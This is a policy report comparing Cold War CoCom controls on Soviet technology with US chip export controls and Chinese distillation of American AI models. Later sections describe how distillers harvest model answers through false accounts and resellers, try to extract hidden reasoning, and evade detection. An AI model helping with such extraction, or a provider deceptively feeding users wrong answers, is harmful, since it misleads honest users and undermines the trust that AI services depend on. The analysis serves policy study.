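Writers who apply CoCom's history to China mostly discuss chips, and they disagree even about those. Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that controls tend to spread, leak and divide the countries enforcing them, and that China makes much better use of what leaks than the Soviet Union did. Galeev and Sastry think that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes" and that the outcome now depends on tracking chips and getting allies to enforce the rules. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, thinks controls mainly strengthen the target's own industry. Defenders of the chip controls reply that computing power matters most and that China is short of it.

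### Spreading controls and reluctant allies

The Biden administration promised a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a small number of technologies. Lind and Mastanduno expected the controls to expand for the same reasons CoCom's did: civilian and military technology overlap, presidents use controls to punish unrelated behaviour, and politicians compete to look tough. The October 2023 rules extended licensing requirements to 43 more countries, and the December 2024 rules added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment.

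Politics can also weaken controls. According to AsiaOne's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, an interagency committee approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for the Entity List, but the Trump administration held off on listing them to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

Allies had less to lose from export controls under CoCom than they do now. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10 percent of members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. No committee now makes decisions that bind every supplier at once. Chinese companies stockpiled Dutch and Japanese equipment after Washington announced its controls but before the Dutch and Japanese governments announced theirs.

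CoCom's treatment of China supports this concern. During the Korean War, its members restricted trade with China more severely than trade with the Soviet Union, but dropped the difference in 1957, after the fighting had ended. Gray's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* attributes the earlier consensus partly to trust in American security guarantees and to China's economic weakness, both of which are less reliable now.

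On the other hand, almost every advanced chip depends on American software or tools, so Washington needs less consent from allies than it did when France could supply its own milling machines. But using that power can drive business away from American companies. Lind and Mastanduno report that these companies' share of the satellite market fell from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005, as foreign companies designed satellites without American parts to escape US rules.

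Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, wants a new CoCom. He credits the old one with helping to win the Cold War and notes that post-Soviet Russia looked like early-1950s America. But the Soviet Union's poor absorption of foreign technology could also explain why Russia lagged. Lind and Mastanduno oppose a new CoCom because countries such as South Korea might refuse to join if membership meant choosing sides.

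Galeev and Sastry don't measure CoCom's effect on the technology gap, and they conclude that its results were mixed. Their argument for tracking chips is more persuasive. They favour a registry because officials don't know where exported chips are. But the smugglers in the Super Micro case moved serial-number stickers onto dummy servers, so a registry would need a check that is harder to fake, such as chips that report their own location.

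### What better absorption implies

If the Soviet Union lagged mainly because it absorbed technology poorly, a rival that absorbs it well should worry the West more. Lind and Mastanduno point out that China supplies 80 percent of the world's solar-cell exports and 80 percent of its lithium-ion batteries. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, used older lithography machines to make chips that the controls were meant to deny it.

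China's solar industry grew with Australian expertise and Californian investment, so it shows what China can do with open access. Progress in advanced chips has been more expensive. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* puts the cost of SMIC's most advanced process at 40 to 50 percent above that of the equivalent at Taiwan's TSMC, with about a third of the yield. If the extra cost is per wafer, each working chip costs about 4.2 to 4.5 times as much.

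A country that makes good use of foreign technology gains more from every smuggled machine, but it also loses more from every machine it fails to get. Lind and Mastanduno do not draw this implication from their premise of good absorption, which makes leaks more serious but does not show that denial is pointless.

### Whether controls build up the rival's industry

Lewis describes several cases in which foreign companies replaced American suppliers. When the United States blocked satellite exports, the European Union subsidised its own component makers, and China continued to develop its Long March rockets. After the United States refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkey built its own. American limits on computer performance in the 1990s were also easy to evade because buyers could combine several chips that each fell below the limit.

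AI researchers have adapted similarly. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that scarcity led Chinese companies to develop training methods that use computing power very efficiently. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power but notes that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive models.

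These cases show that controls can encourage substitutes, but not how much of the new industry would have appeared anyway. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* says China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips for decades, but that the controls greatly accelerated the effort. The H200 complicates Lewis's argument. Beijing restricted imports of the chip even after Washington allowed its sale, so selling more chips would not necessarily have kept China dependent on American ones.

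Lewis also concedes that a few controls succeeded, such as those on designs for military jet-engine components. He says they worked because they focused on know-how as much as on finished products, which is close to what the Bucy task force recommended.

### The case for the chip controls

Defenders of the controls prefer to judge them by how much computing power each country has. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. The American chips were also more powerful on average, so the gap in computing power was wider than the roughly three-to-one gap in chip numbers. CSIS cautions that the totals are not decisive, because China might be able to concentrate enough of its chips where they matter most.

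Asia Society argues that controls work even if a Chinese company eventually gets its model, because having to use inferior chips or rent better ones abroad raises the company's costs and slows it down. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief makes the same point about smuggling, which raises the cost of each chip.

Almost any embargo would pass this test, as with the middle position that OTA described in 1979. Even without controls, American companies might have bought far more chips than Chinese companies, so the gap in computing power does not measure what the controls achieved, and evidence of actual delays is more useful.

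The Business Times reported in November 2026 that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). If its releases were evenly spaced a year apart, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. The extra three months would add substantially to a lag that recent estimates put at four to seven months.

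Moonshot's expectation is a forecast reported by anonymous sources, and the new rule may not cut off all of the company's access. Another developer, Z.AI, has already found a partial substitute for model size. While its planned model of about 3 trillion parameters was behind schedule, it released one built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design makes the released model perform like models three or four times that size.

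### What a model's answers resemble

None of these writers compares a model's answers with the things Soviet engineers copied, so the comparisons below are this report's inferences. Goodman's term for the Ryad computers, "functional duplication", describes distillation better than "reverse engineering", the term Wildeford and Bearman use in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, because a distiller reproduces some of what the American model does without learning how it works inside. The Ryad engineers had to design their own hardware, whereas training does most of the equivalent work automatically.

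A model's answers can be more like samples, blueprints or keystone equipment, depending on how the distiller uses them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, describes four uses.

- The distiller can collect finished answers as training examples. They are most like samples of a product, although a chip sample did not teach a Soviet factory how to make the chip.
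- It can try to extract the hidden reasoning behind an answer, which is closer to a blueprint.
- It can have the American model remove errors and poor material from its training data.
- It can have the American model grade its own model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

In the last two uses, the American model works like keystone equipment such as the Fairchild/Xincom tester. The Soviets could keep a tester they had bought, while a distiller loses the use of the model when the supplier closes its account, though it keeps the answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters, in the review carried by The Straits Times, that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

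### Licences, diversion and espionage

American export licensing hardly covers distillation. According to CNAS, the Bureau of Industry and Security does not count answering requests over the internet as supplying a controlled item. Putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List might therefore not stop an American company from answering its requests. CNAS proposes a presidential emergency order that would let the government ban companies from providing such services to named developers.

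Lawyers disagree about whether distillation is theft. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests sanctions under a law against stealing trade secrets, but notes that applying it to a model's answers would be novel. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, replies that a company can hardly claim that the answers it gives to any customer are secret. He would use computer-fraud law against people who return through false accounts after a company has cut them off.

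Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if distillers obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but he saw no evidence that they had. OpenAI has since disclosed an attempt to extract this reasoning. That makes Sokhansanj's argument less secure for hidden reasoning, though it remains strong for ordinary answers.

In CoCom's terms, distillation through false accounts is closer to diversion than to espionage, though this is again an inference. The supplier sells the service openly, and a middleman hides a customer the supplier would have refused. CNAS describes "transfer stations", which resell access to American models through servers concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore. The leading reseller of access to Claude had completed more than 50,000 transactions. Another reseller listed the cost of getting banned as an ordinary business expense. Extracting hidden reasoning is closer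 to espionage, because the supplier does not offer that reasoning to anyone.

CoCom had more power over diversion than over spying, but Bruchhausen's equipment had to pass through customs, and a model's answer does not.

### Whether chip limits restrain a distiller

Chip limits make distillation more attractive but also restrict what a distiller can do with the answers. Take a hypothetical model that requires 100 units of computing power to develop without American answers and 60 with them. A developer with 200 units saves 40 by distilling. A developer with 70 can build the model only by distilling, and one with 40 cannot build it at all. Tighter limits can therefore push some developers to distil while stopping others from building the model.

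CNAS argues that distillers use American chips to generate their training data, which frees their own chips for other work, but that they still need chips to train and run their own models. IAPS also argues that chip controls restrict distillation even though distillation partly circumvents them.

The delay to Z.AI's large model, GLM-5.5, is the best evidence so far that restrictions on distillation and chips reinforce each other. One person familiar with the project told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly to blame for the model missing its planned November release, and that the new computing rules could push it into 2027. If this account is right, chips are not the only constraint, and distillation cannot fully replace them. But the account comes from a single anonymous source, and a company that has missed a deadline may prefer to blame the US government.

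The quantities are less informative. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic detected contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, and compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. But DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges. If they were of average length, it collected about 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's own training set. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek was nevertheless among China's strongest developers. It may have used other American models or had exchanges that Anthropic didn't detect, but the number of exchanges alone cannot explain its success.

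### Four conditions compared

Only the last row of this table draws on a published comparison, by Lind and Mastanduno, which concerns technology in general. The rest is inference by this report's author.

| Condition | Soviet copying of chips and computers | Chinese distillation of American models |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of access | Samples easy to get; production equipment available through smugglers at a high price | Easy through accounts and resellers, but suppliers can cut off access |
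| Cost of copying | Years of engineering for each design | Low compared with training a base model; collection can start within a day of a release |
| Need for controlled inputs | High: chipmaking equipment and pure materials | Low for adapting an existing model; high for training a leading model or serving many users |
| Absorption | Poor in civilian industry, better in the military | Good, if the developer already has a strong base model |

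The Soviet record is most relevant as evidence that copying does not remove the need for controlled inputs. Copying IBM's instruction set did not give the Soviets fast circuits, just as copying a model's answers does not give a developer chips. As with supercomputers, export controls should work best where sheer computing power matters most.

The Soviet record is least relevant to the speed of copying. A Soviet team needed years to copy a chip, but when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Like the Soviet team, a distiller still has to wait for the original. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers whose experiment used OpenAI's answers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Outsiders also cannot distil a model its owner uses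 only internally, so a company can protect its lead by delaying a release, without any export licensing.

In the East German data, espionage helped most in sectors already close to the West. CNAS notes that a stronger base model can benefit from more advanced training. This suggests that distillation would help China's best developers more than its weakest. IAPS adds that a teacher model's answers can interact unpredictably with the student model's earlier training and do not always improve the student.

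Copies also spread more easily than they did in the Cold War. A smuggled grinder could serve only one factory at a time, but once a Chinese developer releases a distilled model, others can distil that model without going through an American company. Soviet computers seldom sold abroad, even in the Eastern bloc, so IBM lost few customers to copying. Chinese models, by contrast, compete with American ones, and Just Security argues that distillation erodes the economic basis of the American lead.

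### Identity checks and altered answers

An identity check on a new account has the same weakness as CoCom's end-user certificates, because the customer can lie. But a company that runs a model can see every question users ask it, while the resident staff at a Soviet computer centre could not monitor use that fully. CNAS notes that resellers can hide who is asking and from where, but not the question itself.

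A model's developer does not always see the requests sent to it. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' requests with developers. A distiller can also divide its requests among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole campaign. CNAS therefore wants American companies to exchange coded fingerprints of suspicious requests, with government assurances that this would not break competition law.

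This would be a kind of CoCom for companies, and like CoCom it would depend on its least careful member. If Chinese developers turned to OpenAI after Anthropic improved its defences, as anonymous sources claimed, they behaved like the Soviet buyers who went to France when Toshiba Machine refused them. Coordination should still be easier than it was for CoCom, because there are only a few leading suppliers, all under American law.

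A supplier can also change what it gives the distiller. It can hide the model's reasoning, which is like selling a machine without its technical manual, or add a watermark, a hidden pattern in the answers that could help to identify copies. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports Treasury Secretary Bessent's claim that officials were finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. Watermarks would be better evidence of copying than similar answers, but a Chinese model could also acquire them by training on American models' text from the public internet.

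Deliberately giving suspected distillers wrong answers would be the closest equivalent to the CIA's doctored products. The CIA knew from Vetrov's papers what the KGB wanted, while an AI company has to guess which customers are distillers. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 95 percent of distillers' accounts but also flags 1 percent of honest ones. The company would then give wrong answers to more than ten honest customers for every distiller it caught. Distillers can also run the code or check the mathematical results they receive and discard the failures, whereas the CIA designed its products to pass inspection.
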